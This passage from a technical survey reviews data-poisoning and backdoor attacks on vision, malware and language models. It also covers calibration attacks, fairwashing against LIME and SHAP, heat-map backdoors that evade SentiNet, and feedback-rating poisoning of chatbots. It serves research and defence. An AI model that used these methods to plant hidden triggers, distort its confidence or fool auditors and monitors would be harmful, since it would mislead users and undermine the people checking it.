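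With 75 poisoned pictures, this attack succeeded more than half the time on half of the classes. But many developers train on randomly cropped and flipped copies of their pictures, which made a trigger in one corner almost useless. Repeating the trigger in all four corners made the attack work despite this training. A faint four-corner trigger needed at least 300 poisoned pictures, but the attacker could switch to a bolder version once the model was in use. In every case where the faint trigger worked more than 20% of the time, the bolder one almost always worked.

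These attacks require the attacker to train a model of their own. *A new Backdoor Attack in CNNs by training set corruption* (Barni, Kallas and Tondi, 2019) proposed a simpler attack that adds a fixed pattern of wavy stripes to pictures of the target class. However, attacks with simple patterns tend to require many poisoned pictures.

*Checkerboard* also uses a fixed pattern, but derives it mathematically. The idea is that a trigger is easy to learn if it stands out from the ways in which natural pictures differ from one another. Let $\Sigma$ be the covariance matrix of natural pictures, which records how their pixel values vary together, and suppose the trigger adds $\alpha\delta$ to every picture, where $\delta$ is the pattern and $\alpha$ its strength. The size of the shift relative to natural variation is then

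$$\frac{\alpha^2}{2}\,\delta^{\top}\Sigma^{-1}\delta$$

This is large when $\delta$ points in a direction in which natural pictures hardly vary. Neighbouring pixels in a photograph usually have similar brightness, so a pattern that alternates from one pixel to the next is very unusual. Under a simple model of this similarity, the attacker has to maximise

$$\lambda \sum_{i,j\ \text{neighbours}} (g_i - g_j)^2 + \beta \sum_i g_i^2, \qquad -1 \le g_i \le 1$$

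where $g_i$ is the change in brightness at pixel $i$, and $\lambda$ and $\beta$ are positive constants. Both sums are largest when every pixel is at one extreme and its neighbours above, below and to either side are at the other. The solution is a checkerboard with squares one pixel wide, and finding it takes no training data and no model.

A clean-label attack may now need very few poisoned pictures. On CIFAR-10, Checkerboard reached a success rate of 95.72% by altering 20 of 50,000 training pictures, with no pixel changed by more than 10 steps on a scale of 255. A model trained on clean data gave the target label to 5.2% of the same triggered inputs. Altering a single picture gave a success rate of 74.41%. With 20 pictures, the method of Turner and colleagues reached 0.57%, the stripes 0.36%, and the best rival with the same limit on pixel changes 10.18%. Comparing the methods at 20 pictures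 favors Checkerboard, since Turner and colleagues used hundreds for their strongest results.

Some datasets and models need more than 20 altered pictures. On a set of larger photographs in 100 classes, the attack needed 520, or 40% of the target class, to reach a success rate of 83.76%. With 460, it reached only 59.23%. A vision transformer, a newer type of network, learned the CIFAR-10 backdoor much less well when trained from scratch, with a success rate of 35.77% from 20 pictures and 53.58% from 100. The small training set may explain this more than the network's design does, because a transformer already trained on millions of photographs reached 79.21% on the larger pictures.

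These pictures are hard to spot because the changes are faint and the labels are correct, so a check for wrong labels won't catch them. But to use the backdoor, the attacker must add a pattern one pixel wide to the input. This practically requires access to the digital file, because a camera would not reproduce a printed checkerboard pixel for pixel.

### Four ways to mislead an object detector

An attacker targeting an object detector can aim for more than a wrong class. *BadDet+* (Dunnett, Arablouei and colleagues, 2026) traces four kinds of attack to BadDet, a 2022 work that defined them for object detection. In the basic version of each, the attacker puts the trigger in some training pictures and edits the list of objects that serves as each picture's label.

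| Effect | Change to the training label | Example on the road |
|---|---|---|
| False object | Add a box of the target class at the trigger | The car reports a pedestrian where there is only a sticker |
| Missing object | Delete the box of the object that carries the trigger | The car does not report a cyclist wearing a certain badge |
| One object misclassified | Change the class of the object that carries the trigger | A stop sign with a sticker becomes a speed limit |
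| All objects misclassified | Change the class of every object in the picture | One trigger in the scene turns every car and sign into a "person" |

Researchers have reported very high success rates for some of these attacks, but Dunnett and colleagues found problems with how the researchers measured success. A detector can draw several boxes around the same object. Earlier studies counted a misclassification as successful if one of the boxes had the target class, even if another box still had the true one. A car that receives both "stop sign" and "speed limit" for the same sign might well stop.

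Dunnett and colleagues repeated the BadDet attack on MS-COCO and measured how often the target class and the true class each appeared for triggered objects. On the FCOS detector, the target class appeared for 99.45% of these objects, but the true class also appeared for 75.94%, so the attack replaced the true label for at most about 24%. The true class remained for 44.74% of objects on Faster R-CNN and 58.34% on DINO, two other detectors.

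Some studies of attacks that make objects disappear inferred success from a fall in mean average precision, the usual overall score for detectors. That score also falls when the model draws duplicate boxes or slightly misplaces them, so a lower score doesn't prove that any objects disappeared. When Dunnett and colleagues counted missing objects directly, they found that one published attack removed only 28.65% of objects on the FCOS detector, but 97.89% on DINO.

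They also pointed out that earlier studies trained and tested with the trigger in one fixed place. In *DETOUR*, Liu, Qiao and colleagues (2026) trained detectors with a BadNets-style square in the top left corner of each picture. Averaged over six attack goals, the success rate was 94.37% with the square in that corner, but 20.54% when they averaged over positions across the whole picture. In a related test, a trigger trained at 50 pixels across worked 87% of the time at that size and less than 10% of the time at 10 pixels, which is roughly how small it would look with the camera five times farther away.

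Liu and colleagues avoided this problem by varying the trigger during training. They photographed a mug from many angles and pasted it into the training pictures at different sizes and positions. The backdoor worked 91.35% of the time on average across positions. They assumed an attacker who controls the whole training process, and they poisoned 30% of the pictures for misclassification and 70% for disappearance. Someone who contributes a few photographs to a public collection could not control training or poison that many pictures.

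The remedy that Dunnett and colleagues propose for the duplicate labels, BadDet+, also requires control of training. It adds a penalty to the loss function:

$$\mathcal{P} = \sum_{j} -\log\big[1 - \sigma(s_j - \tau)\big]$$

The sum covers the predicted boxes $j$ that overlap strongly with an object carrying the trigger. For each box, $s_j$ is the model's raw score for the object's true class, $\tau$ is a threshold, and $\sigma$ maps the result to the range from 0 to 1. The penalty grows without limit as the model's confidence in the true class rises, so training lowers that score. The rest of the loss trains the model to predict the target class, or to report nothing if the attacker wants the object to go undetected.

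With the penalty, detectors still assigned the true class to at most 3.18% of triggered objects on MS-COCO, and they assigned the target class to at least 97.27%. A hired trainer or someone who publishes a finished model can add this penalty, but someone who supplies only data cannot. Without the penalty, duplicate labels persisted on FCOS and Faster R-CNN even when Dunnett and colleagues poisoned as many pictures as they could.

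Their criticism doesn't apply equally to every detector. On road signs with YOLOv5, a fast detector, the original BadDet attack did better than BadDet+. The target class appeared for 96.57% of triggered signs, and the true class remained for only 3.14%. Data poisoning alone can evidently replace labels on some detectors without leaving many of the true ones, so a developer shouldn't assume that an attacker needs control of training.

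### Printed and physical triggers

A trigger on a real object has to work despite changes in light, distance and viewing angle. An attacker with a backdoor can choose an ordinary object as the trigger and teach the model to react to it, which is an advantage over someone who has to design a sticker to fool an untampered model. However, a model trained on digital copies of the object may not recognise the real one.

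To test this, Dunnett and colleagues trained detectors on street photographs with a blue square added digitally as the trigger, then tested them on similar digital pictures and on photographs of signs that carried a physical trigger. The table gives their results for BadDet+, averaged over three trigger placements.

| Detector | Target class reported, digital / physical (%) | True class still reported, digital / physical (%) | Object missing, digital / physical (%) |
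|---|---|---|---|
| FCOS | 96.4 / 85.2 | 6.8 / 44.4 | 93.8 / 59.6 |
| Faster R-CNN | 97.8 / 89.8 | 4.1 / 26.8 | 94.9 / 62.0 |
| DINO | 95.7 / 81.5 | 2.0 / 18.5 | 97.8 / 85.2 |
| YOLOv5 | 92.0 / 67.7 | 7.5 / 30.9 | 93.0 / 65.6 |

The first two columns show misclassification attacks, and the last shows disappearance attacks. Physical triggers were less effective on every detector, which reported the true class much more often. The older BadDet attack did even worse on Faster R-CNN. With physical triggers, the detector reported the target class for 94.06% of signs but still reported the true class for 99.01%. Even so, a disappearance attack that hides about 60% of the signs it targets would be a serious hazard on the road.

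The mug results from Liu and colleagues count as digital in this comparison. Their trigger is a real mug photographed from several angles, but they inserted it digitally into the test pictures. Those pictures vary the mug's size, position and angle but don't reproduce the shadows, blur or partial obstruction of a street scene, so 91.35% may be too high for a mug on an actual pavement.

Zhao and colleagues reported the best physical results, using the label-only attack that makes a detector label a person under an umbrella as a "stop sign" or miss the person entirely. They filmed nine videos with a phone. In six, the person held the umbrella steadily, in light ranging from indoor lighting to strong sun and at distances up to 17 metres. Average success rates on two YOLO detectors were between 98.8% and 99.7% in those six videos, and between 95.4% and 98.0% in the other three, where the umbrella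 moved around.

The trigger probably holds up so well because it depends on where the two boxes lie, not on a particular colour or print. The top of the person's box must fall within the height of the umbrella's box, and both of its sides must fall within the umbrella box's width. That arrangement looks much the same in sun and shade. The disappearance results avoid the problem of duplicate labels, since Zhao and colleagues counted a success only when the detector did not report the person at all.

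The evidence is narrower than it might seem from the 17,100 frames, because successive frames of a video are nearly identical and the three videos with a moving umbrella used only two people and two umbrellas in total. The backdoor also sometimes activated when the umbrella was not quite in position. This happened in 0.5% to 3.9% of frames on average, and in 11% in the worst video.

The umbrella arrangement, like the busy crossings that Chen and colleagues used as triggers, could appear in a user's own test pictures. If it is as common in the standard MS-COCO validation set as in the training set, about 75 of the 5,000 validation pictures would activate the backdoor. Even so, the detectors' overall scores fell by no more than 0.9 points.

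## How can a wrong output pass for a right one?

Most of the attacks described so far change a class name, which anyone who can see the object can easily check. A distance in metres, a confidence score or an explanation of how a model reached its decision is much harder to check, and an attacker can falsify one of these while leaving the class name unchanged.

### A smaller box for a car that seems farther away

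Cheap driver-assistance systems rely on a camera to warn of collisions. A detector draws a box around each car ahead, and a second, much smaller network estimates the car's distance from its box. The most useful clue is the height of the box, because distant cars look smaller. Shahzad, Hanif and colleagues (2025), in *ShrinkBox*, model the relation as

$$d = \frac{k}{h} + c$$

where $d$ is the distance, $h$ is the height of the box, and $k$ and $c$ are constants fitted to real measurements.

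Suppose $c = 0$ and an attacker cuts the area of a car's box by 34% without changing its shape. This multiplies the box's height by $\sqrt{0.66} \approx 0.81$. The estimated distance is inversely proportional to that height, so a car 20 metres away appears to be $20 / 0.81 \approx 24.6$ metres away, even though the detector still reports a car in the right place in the image.

Shahzad and colleagues planted a backdoor that makes cars seem about 5 metres farther away. For each poisoned label, they used the formula to calculate the box's height for a car 5 metres farther away, then shrank the width by the same percentage. With $c = 0$, the box keeps $d/(d+5)$ of its height. A car at 50 metres loses 17% of its box area, which is hard to see, but a car at 10 metres loses 56%. The poisoned labels for nearby cars, where an error is most dangerous, are therefore the easiest to spot.

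The experiment used KITTI, a standard collection of street scenes, and poisoned only cars that were 10 to 60 metres away and not heavily hidden. This left 14,800 eligible boxes in the training set and 1,701 in the test set. The trigger was a picture of a Poké Ball pasted over the middle of the car, 40% as tall as the box. With 4% of the eligible boxes poisoned, or about 590, the attack succeeded 96% of the time on a medium-sized YOLO detector. The average distance error on cars with the trigger rose from 1.67 to 5.51 metres.

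These two results seem to come from different models, since an error of 5.5 metres matches the detector trained with 50% of the eligible boxes poisoned. The difference is probably small, because Shahzad and colleagues found that detectors with success rates of at least 95% generally had errors of about 5 metres or more. If one car is closing on another at 50 km/h, a 5-metre error would make a warning set for a fixed distance come about 0.36 seconds late. Shahzad and colleagues did not test how late the warnings would be.

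The 96% success rate may also be too high for nearby cars. An attack succeeds if the predicted height is closer to the shrunken label's height than to the true height, but the calculation includes only predictions that overlap the shrunken label by at least 60%. (Overlap is the area the two boxes share divided by the total area they cover.) For a car at 10 metres, a box of the correct size overlaps the shrunken one by only 44%, so the calculation leaves that car out when it should count it as a failure.

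Mean average precision can miss an attack that makes a detector draw shrunken boxes when a trigger is present, because it compares predictions with the test labels. If a developer sets aside part of a poisoned dataset for testing, the test labels are shrunken too, and a shrunken prediction matches them. If the test labels are correct, the pictures normally don't contain the trigger, and the detector behaves normally. To expose the attack, the developer would need pictures with both the trigger and correct boxes. Even then, a box missing 34% of its area overlaps the true box by 66%, which passes the common threshold of 50%.

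However, the score did show signs of the attack when few boxes were poisoned. With 1% of the eligible boxes poisoned, three YOLO detectors scored 7 to 15 points lower on cars with the trigger than on clean ones, even when the test labels were shrunken. The gap became negligible only when about 5% or more were poisoned, just above the level that gave the 96% success rate. Anyone who looked through the pictures would see the Poké Balls, although Shahzad and colleagues describe the poisoned labels as hard to spot.

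They call ShrinkBox the first backdoor attack, to their knowledge, that specifically targets box size. However, the backdoor that Lin and colleagues planted in Mask R-CNN in 2018 (see the previous section) also changed box sizes, so only the controlled amount of shrinking and the measured effect on distance are new.

### Confidence scores that no longer mean anything

A model is calibrated if its confidence scores match how often it is right. Of the answers it gives with 80% confidence, 80% should be correct. The usual measure of how far a model departs from this is the expected calibration error:

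$$\mathrm{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{N}\,\big|\mathrm{acc}(B_m) - \mathrm{conf}(B_m)\big|$$

To compute expected calibration error, a tester sorts a model's answers into groups by confidence and finds the gap between accuracy and average confidence in each group. The tester then averages the gaps, weighting each by its group's share of the answers. If a model gives every answer with 80% confidence but is right only half the time, its error is 0.3.

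Calibration matters because many systems act automatically on confident answers and send doubtful ones to a person. An attacker who controls the confidence score can decide which answers a person checks without changing any labels.

In *Calibration Attacks*, Obadinma, Zhu and Guo (2024) used a program that tries small changes to a picture and keeps those that move the model's confidence in the desired direction without altering the label. In the black-box version, the attacker needs only the model's probabilities. The table shows the results for a model that recognises German traffic signs with 97.2% accuracy both before and after the attacks.

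| Attack | Average confidence (%) | Expected calibration error |
|---|---|---|
| None | 98.0 | 0.019 |
| Lower all confidence scores | 59.1 | 0.396 |
| Raise all confidence scores | 99.8 | 0.029 |
| Lower for correct labels, raise for wrong ones | 59.7 | 0.419 |
| Random scores | 59.9 | 0.399 |

Raising the scores did little harm because the model was nearly always right anyway. It would matter more for a less accurate model. Lowering confidence for correct labels and raising it for wrong ones is the most damaging attack on a system that relies on a threshold, since it sends correct labels for review and lets wrong ones through. If the model has accuracy $q$ and $K$ classes, the attack could at best give every wrong answer a confidence of 1 and every right answer a confidence of $1/K$. The calibration error would then be

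$$(1-q) + q\left(1 - \frac{1}{K}\right) = 1 - \frac{q}{K}$$

For a model with 100 classes and 88.1% accuracy, this limit is 0.99, and the attack reached 0.606. The attacker must know the correct labels, which is easy when preparing a few pictures by hand.

Detectors built for ordinary adversarial examples often miss these attacks. Obadinma and colleagues report AUROC, the probability that a detector ranks a random tampered example above a random clean one, where 0.5 is chance. On the traffic signs, one detector scored 0.99 against an ordinary black-box attack, 0.83 against one that lowered the model's confidence and 0.50 against one that raised it. But the same detector scored at least 0.94 when the attacker had full access to the model and used a different method, so some of these attacks are still easy to catch.

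Temperature scaling, a common recalibration method that divides the model's raw scores by a constant, doesn't help much either. It left the calibration error at 0.396 after the attack that lowers confidence for correct labels and raises it for wrong ones. A new method that raises low confidence scores reduced the error to 0.097. It assumes that an accurate model is rarely unsure, so it could also hide genuine doubt about an unusual sign.

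An attacker can also train the effect into the model. Zeng, Jin and colleagues (2024), in *Uncertainty is Fragile*, trained language models on 2,000 multiple-choice questions, half of which contained a trigger. For those questions, training pushed the probabilities towards an even split between the options but kept the original answer slightly ahead. The attack succeeded on 97.2% of questions for one model and on all of them for the other three.

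That success rate is a lenient measure because it counts any increase in uncertainty, however small. The backdoor also worked less reliably outside its training conditions. For one model, Mistral-7B, the rate fell to 57.2% on medical questions. However, further training on clean questions did not remove the backdoor from Mistral-7B, and deleting the 20% of its weights closest to zero reduced the success rate only to 76.8%.

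Many users of language models don't see these probabilities and instead ask the model to state its confidence in words or as a percentage. Obadinma and Zhu (2025), in *On the Robustness of Verbal Confidence of LLMs in Adversarial Attacks*, lowered the average stated confidence by up to 30% with typos, synonyms and added words. But the answers often changed too, so this is a less precise way to mislead someone about a correct answer. They mainly tested Llama-3-8B and GPT-3.5, which are now old models.

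### When the owner fakes the doubt

The attacker may be the organisation that runs the model. *Confidential Guardian* (Rabanser, Shamsabadi and colleagues, 2025) describes a lender that wants to turn away certain applicants without openly rejecting them. The lender trains its model to be unsure about them, then sends them through a slow or demanding review on the grounds that the model could not decide.

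Their attack, Mirage, uses ordinary training for everyone else. For the targeted group, it trains the model to give the correct class a probability of

$$\varepsilon + \frac{1-\varepsilon}{C}$$

and each other class $(1-\varepsilon)/C$, where $C$ is the number of classes and $\varepsilon$ is a small number. With two classes and $\varepsilon = 0.2$, the correct class gets 60% and the other 40%. The model still favours the right answer, but it would fall below a threshold of, say, 70%.

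In one experiment, the targeted group was people under 35 with low credit scores who wanted a loan for home improvements, about 2% of the data. Accuracy was 91.7% before the attack and 91.8% after it, so an accuracy audit would not detect the attack. The expected calibration error rose from 0.009 to 0.029, which is still small because the formula averages over everyone. Among predictions at the confidence level the attack aimed for, the gap between confidence and accuracy was 0.11.

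Rabanser and colleagues therefore propose that an auditor check each confidence level separately, using people whose true outcomes are known. The lender may want to keep its model's weights secret, but it must not be able to swap in an honest model for the audit. A zero-knowledge proof, a cryptographic method for proving a statement without revealing the data behind it, lets the auditor verify that the scores come from the model the lender committed to.

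The proof took 0.42 seconds per applicant for the loan model and 333 seconds per picture for a model that estimates age from photographs. At that rate, 1,000 pictures would take nearly four days. The audit also fails if the auditor's data contain too few people from the targeted group, and the auditor may not know which group that is. A poor result does not prove bad intent, because models can be badly calibrated by accident.

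### Making a biased model look fair

Someone who wants to know whether a model discriminates may ask which facts about a person influenced its decision. LIME and SHAP are two widely used tools for this. LIME takes one person's record, creates many artificial variants by changing the entries slightly, and runs the model on each. It then fits a simple formula $g$ to the model's answers $f$ by minimising

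$$\sum_{x'} \big[f(x') - g(x')\big]^2\, \pi_x(x') + \Omega(g)$$

where the weight $\pi_x(x')$ is larger for variants $x'$ that are closer to the original record $x$, and $\Omega(g)$ penalises complicated formulas. If $g$ gives race a large coefficient, race mattered. The common version of SHAP works similarly, but it replaces some entries with typical values and chooses the weights so that the contributions of all the entries add up to the difference between this decision and the average one.

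Both tools judge the model by its answers about people who don't exist. Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2019), in *Fooling LIME and SHAP*, took advantage of this by combining two classifiers:

$$e(x) = \begin{cases} f(x) & \text{if } x \text{ looks like a real record} \\ \psi(x) & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Here $f$ is a biased classifier and $\psi$ is a harmless one. A third classifier selects which of the two produces the output. The attacker trains this third classifier on real records and artificial variants, which are easy to tell apart because the variants often contain unlikely combinations of entries.

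Slack and colleagues tested the method on COMPAS, a dataset of 6,172 defendants in Florida. Their biased classifier used race alone to predict whether a defendant was high-risk, while the harmless one used a made-up feature unrelated to race. In one example without the disguise, LIME gave race a coefficient of −0.42 and every other feature zero. With the disguise, race dropped to zero and the made-up feature got 0.42. LIME ranked the made-up feature as the most important one for every defendant in the test set.

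The attack was less effective against SHAP. It removed race from the top of SHAP's feature ranking for 84% of defendants, but for only 67% when the harmless classifier used two made-up features. The model built to evade SHAP also lost some of its bias, because it sometimes classified real people's records as artificial. Its outputs matched the biased classifier's on 91% of real COMPAS records, and on 75% of those in a dataset about crime in US communities. The version designed for LIME did not work against SHAP, so an attacker benefits from knowing which tool the auditor will use.

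Researchers call making an unfair model appear fair "fairwashing". One defence is to look for the switch between the two classifiers. *Crushing the Evidence* (2026) describes a 2023 method by Carmichael and Scheirer that compares how a model behaves on real and altered data, and also changes how the explanation tool chooses its artificial records. The paper reports that this method reliably catches models built the way Slack and colleagues describe, but it also presents a newer way to evade detection. *SHLIME* (2025) revisits the COMPAS experiment and reports that some combinations of LIME and SHAP are better at revealing the hidden bias.

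Such repairs may have limits. *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026), a review, cites a proof that fairwashing remains possible even when all the model's predictions are public, if the auditor relies on explanations produced afterwards instead of inspecting the model. The review adds that this does not make such audits useless.

An auditor could ignore explanations and compare decisions across groups. This would easily expose the COMPAS classifier, which treated every African American defendant one way and everyone else the other. The comparison works only if the auditor sees a representative sample of decisions. *Exposing the Illusion of Fairness* (2025) describes earlier work in which a company chooses a sample that looks fair but still resembles the biased data it came from. The safest evidence is therefore a set of real decisions the auditor collected independently.

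### Explanations that hide a backdoor

For pictures, an explanation is often a heat map of the pixels that most affected the label. Many of these maps are based on the gradient, which measures how much the output would change if a pixel changed slightly. Common neural networks are made up of many flat pieces joined at sharp edges, like a roof. Someone who steps over the ridge stays at almost the same height, but the slope reverses. Similarly, a tiny change to a picture can leave the output almost the same but completely change the gradient. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) summarises earlier constructions in which the map can change by an arbitrarily large amount.

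The attacker may not need the model's weights. In *eXIAA*, Pesce and Wei (2025) used only the model's predictions and explanations to alter photographs in a single step. They report that the heat maps changed dramatically while the predicted class stayed the same. *Right Predictions, Misleading Explanations* (2026) extends targeted changes of this kind to models such as CLIP, which match pictures with text.

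An attacker who controls training can make the explanation part of a backdoor. Noppel, Peter and Wressnegger (2022), in *Backdooring Explainable Machine Learning*, fine-tuned a model with the loss

$$(1-\lambda)\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{label}} + \lambda\, \mathrm{dsim}\big(h(x;\Theta),\, r_x\big)$$

The first term trains the model to give the label the attacker wants. In the second, $h(x;\Theta)$ is the explanation for input $x$, $r_x$ is the explanation the attacker wants, and $\mathrm{dsim}$ measures the difference between them. The number $\lambda$ sets the balance between the two aims. For $r_x$, the attacker can choose a fixed heat map, a map that highlights an irrelevant part of the picture, or the map an untampered model would have produced.

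The last option hides the trigger from defences that rely on heat maps. SentiNet, for example, cuts out the highlighted part of a suspicious picture and pastes it onto clean ones. If the clean pictures' labels all change to the same one, the highlighted part is probably a trigger. Noppel and colleagues tested this on CIFAR-10's small photographs, with a four-pixel-wide white square as the trigger. With an ordinary backdoor, a classifier based on SentiNet's measurements correctly identified at least 97% of inputs as triggered or clean. When the backdoor also preserved the original heat map, the classifier was correct for at most 66.4%, compared with 50% for guessing. The attack success rate was still at least 99.8%.

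In a second test, the model classified Android apps as malicious or harmless. The trigger was ten rarely used web addresses, which an attacker can add to an app without affecting how it works. The model classified every malicious app with the trigger as harmless. An analyst who asked for the ten most important features would have seen almost exactly the harmless ones that the attacker had chosen. On apps without the trigger, the overall score hardly changed, but the share of malware warnings that were correct fell from 65.9% to 57.4%, which a user who kept track of false alarms might have noticed.

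A backdoor trained to fool one explanation method generally did not fool the others, so comparing several methods might expose it. Noppel and colleagues expect that an attacker could train a backdoor to fool several methods at once, but they did not test this. They also found that these backdoors change the model's weights more than ordinary backdoors do, which could help a user detect one if they still have an untampered version to compare with.

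## Can the people and programs that supply labels be fooled or turn hostile?

Hostile annotators can plant a backdoor by changing only the labels if they label enough of a collection, as described earlier. But many developers, instead of paying people to label their data, copy labels from antivirus programs or train on user ratings or the outputs of another model, called a teacher. An outsider can fool an antivirus program without touching the developer's files, and anyone with an account can rate a chatbot's replies. The company behind a teacher model has the most control, since it decides every output that the developer's model learns from.

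### Antivirus verdicts

To train a model that recognises malware, a developer needs hundreds of thousands of labelled files, far more than analysts could examine by hand, so many developers copy the verdicts of antivirus products. A common source is VirusTotal, a Google service that scans each submitted file with more than 70 antivirus engines. *Weaponizing Ground Truth* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of EMBER, a public training set whose labels come from VirusTotal. Ordinary users can submit files, and subscribers can download them with their verdicts. An attacker can therefore get a file into other people's training sets with whatever label the engines gave it.

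Antivirus companies also copy one another. In 2010 Kaspersky Lab publicised a test in which it reported ten harmless files to VirusTotal as malicious. Within a week and a half, as many as 14 other companies were flagging them too. Reuters says that Kaspersky created the files, while KrebsOnSecurity (2015) credits a German computer magazine. Boris Sharov, the head of the rival firm Dr.Web, told KrebsOnSecurity about a similar test, in which Dr.Web sent harmless files to a testing laboratory and explained that they were clean. Seven products flagged them anyway, and a week later half of the antivirus products did, although Dr.Web had never flagged them itself.

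In 2015 Reuters published a more serious allegation, which appears in iTnews' *Kaspersky faked malware to harm rivals*. Two anonymous former employees alleged that Kaspersky Lab had secretly tricked rivals' products into flagging harmless files for more than ten years, most heavily between 2009 and 2013. They named Microsoft, AVG and Avast among the targets. They also said the co-founder, Eugene Kaspersky, had ordered some of the attacks, partly to retaliate against companies he thought were copying his software. The company denied ever running such a campaign and called the practice unethical. It said an unknown party had attacked Kaspersky's product in the same way in November 2012.

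Somebody certainly carried out such attacks. In March 2013 many Microsoft customers complained that their antivirus program had quarantined printer software. Microsoft's researchers found that someone had doctored a copy of the legitimate file to look malicious, and the program had flagged the original too. Over the next few months they found thousands of doctored files. AVG's former technology chief described about four waves of bad samples a year for four years. Reuters had no evidence linking Kaspersky to the printer incident, and the companies never identified the culprits, so the claim about who was responsible rests on the word of the two former employees.

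Yang and colleagues showed how an attacker can pass such errors on to learned detectors. An antivirus engine relies heavily on signatures, which are byte patterns taken from known malware, so its verdict can depend on a few bytes. A learned detector instead summarises much larger parts of the file, for example by counting how often each byte value occurs. Write $v(x)$ for the engine's verdict on file $x$ and $\phi(x)$ for the detector's summary of it. The attacker needs an altered file $x'$ for which

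$$v(x') \neq v(x) \quad\text{and}\quad \phi(x') \approx \phi(x)$$

The engine labels $x'$ differently from the original, but the detector can hardly distinguish the two files. If the training set contains enough files like $x'$, the detector learns to give the original the same wrong label, much as a nearest-neighbour classifier would. The attacker doesn't need to know what kind of detector the victim will train.

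The experiment used 13 antivirus engines and eight learned detectors. A training file counted as harmless only if all 13 engines agreed. The targets were 60 Windows programs, half malicious and half harmless, which the detectors labelled correctly before the attack. With 100 poisoned files per target, the detectors mislabelled 92.08% of the targets on average, passing 96.66% of the malicious targets as harmless and flagging 87.50% of the harmless ones as malicious. Without poisoning, the detectors' average F1 score, which combines the share of malware found with the share of warnings that are correct, was 97.43%. The largest drop from poisoning was 0.15 percentage points, in a setting where Microsoft Defender supplied all the labels.

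Yang and colleagues used a hundred poisoned files per target, or about 0.06% of the training set. They attacked all 60 targets together, which took 3.7% of the training set. Two smaller tests suggest that 0.06% can be enough when only one target is attacked. In one, a hundred poisoned files made all eight detectors label the WannaCry ransomware as harmless. In the other, a hundred files made them all label Kaspersky's own scanning program as malicious.

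Six defences gave little protection. The strongest removed the 5% of files in each class with the most suspicious loss values, and the attack still succeeded on 82.14% of the targets. Most of these defences look for training examples that stand out, but the poisoned files closely resemble ordinary programs.

The threat looks more immediate for makers of harmless software than for users who want protection from malware. When Yang and colleagues submitted 30 altered harmless files to VirusTotal, the average number of engines that flagged each one rose from 0 to 25.9. Dataset builders commonly treat about ten warnings as proof of malware, so these files would get the wrong label. For 30 altered malware files, the average fell from 52.4 to 29.4, still far too many to pass as harmless. The study assumes that the victim collects and keeps the poisoned files. It did not test whether removing near-duplicates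 or checking where files came from would have excluded them.

### Ratings from users

Chatbot companies often let users give a reply a thumbs-up or thumbs-down, and some use these ratings to train later versions. A user who does this can choose the prompt and the rating but cannot write the reply. Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Hypnosis*, a study from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology that they have since revised, tested whether this is enough to teach a model false facts. They mainly used a training method called KTO, whose loss for one rated reply is

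$$1-\sigma\big(f\beta\,[\,\log p_{\text{new}}-\log p_{\text{old}}-z_0\,]\big)$$

Here $p_{\text{new}}$ is the probability that the model now gives this reply to the prompt, and $p_{\text{old}}$ is the same probability before this round of training. The rating $f$ is 1 for a thumbs-up and −1 for a thumbs-down. The constant $\beta$ controls how strongly training holds the model to its earlier behaviour, $z_0$ measures how far the model has already moved from that behaviour for this prompt, and $\sigma$ again maps the result to a value between 0 and 1. Training reduces the loss by making thumbs-up replies more likely and thumbs-down replies less likely, but as with ordinary labels, no term in the loss measures truth.

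An attacker can reward a false statement only after the model produces it, and a thumbs-up changes little if the model already produces it every time. The attacker therefore words prompts so that the true and the false reply are both likely, and approves only the false one. The prompts must also resemble the questions that other users will ask later, so that the training affects the answers those users get.

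Hillel and colleagues first measured how much false information this kind of training could teach if the attacker wrote the training examples directly. Ordinary users don't have that access, so the first row of the table is an upper bound. The other rows show what an attacker could do with prompts and ratings alone. In each case, the researchers poisoned 200 of the 2,000 training examples. They used Zephyr-7B, a model with 7 billion parameters, and cross-checked their results on another model of that size.

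| What the attacker wanted to teach | Access | False or insecure answers, multiple choice (%) | False or insecure answers, open questions (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invented facts | Writes the examples | 97 | 93 |
| Invented facts | Prompts and ratings | 51 to 65 (5 before) | No clear effect |
| False financial news | Prompts and ratings | 80.7 (34 before) | No clear effect |
| Insecure program code | Prompts and ratings | 53 | 60 |

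The multiple-choice questions had only two options, so guessing would give 50%. At 51%, the model could no longer reject a claim it used to reject 95% of the time, but it had not clearly adopted the claim. The 65% result, from prompts that included the question the attacker cared about, is better evidence that the model had learned the claim.

People usually ask chatbots open questions, and the poisoning mostly failed to make the model repeat the invented facts when answering them. The model returned to its old answers even when 40% of 5,000 training examples were poisoned. When half of 10,000 were poisoned, it gave false answers 16% of the time, but no ordinary user could supply half the ratings of a popular service.

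Insecure code is a more realistic danger. The attacker rewarded programs that don't check whether a website is genuine, which lets an eavesdropper intercept the data. The model could already write code both ways, and Hillel and colleagues suggest that feedback can more easily shift a model toward one of its existing habits than teach it a new fact. A programmer might not notice the change, since the code still works.

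Poisoned ratings can work even when ordinary ones far outnumber them. On false financial news, the model chose the false answer 73% of the time when the researchers mixed 100 poisoned examples with 10,000 ordinary ones. They conclude that the number of poisoned examples matters more than their share. Scores on a short test of general knowledge barely changed, so a company that relied only on such a test would miss the attack.

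However, the results depend on the training method. With DPO, which learns from pairs of better and worse replies, Hillel and colleagues report 11% for multiple choice and 5% for open questions. They describe the effect as comparable to that of KTO, but it looks much weaker. They also used simulated feedback logs and openly available models, and commercial services may filter ratings in ways that outsiders can't test. Some developers replace human raters with another model, which attackers can try to influence through the text it reads (see "Can an attacker mislead users without changing the model?").

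### Teachers that spoil their own copies

A company that sells access to a model can discourage competitors from copying it through distillation by making the model's outputs useful to customers but harmful as training data. Suppose a classifier gives a picture the probabilities 0.90 for "truck", 0.08 for "car" and 0.02 for "deer". The company could return 0.60, 0.02 and 0.38 instead. A customer who reads only the top label still gets "truck", but a student model trained on the full set of probabilities (the soft label) learns that this truck looks a lot like a deer.

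Orekondy, Schiele and Fritz proposed a systematic way to choose the false probabilities in 2020. Let $g_c$ be the change to a student's weights that would most quickly raise the log-probability of class $c$. Training on a soft label $y$ moves the weights in the direction $\sum_c y_c\,g_c$. The company looks for a false soft label $\tilde y$ that turns this direction as far as possible:

$$\max_{\tilde y}\ \text{angle}\Big(\sum_c \tilde y_c\,g_c,\ \sum_c y_c\,g_c\Big)$$

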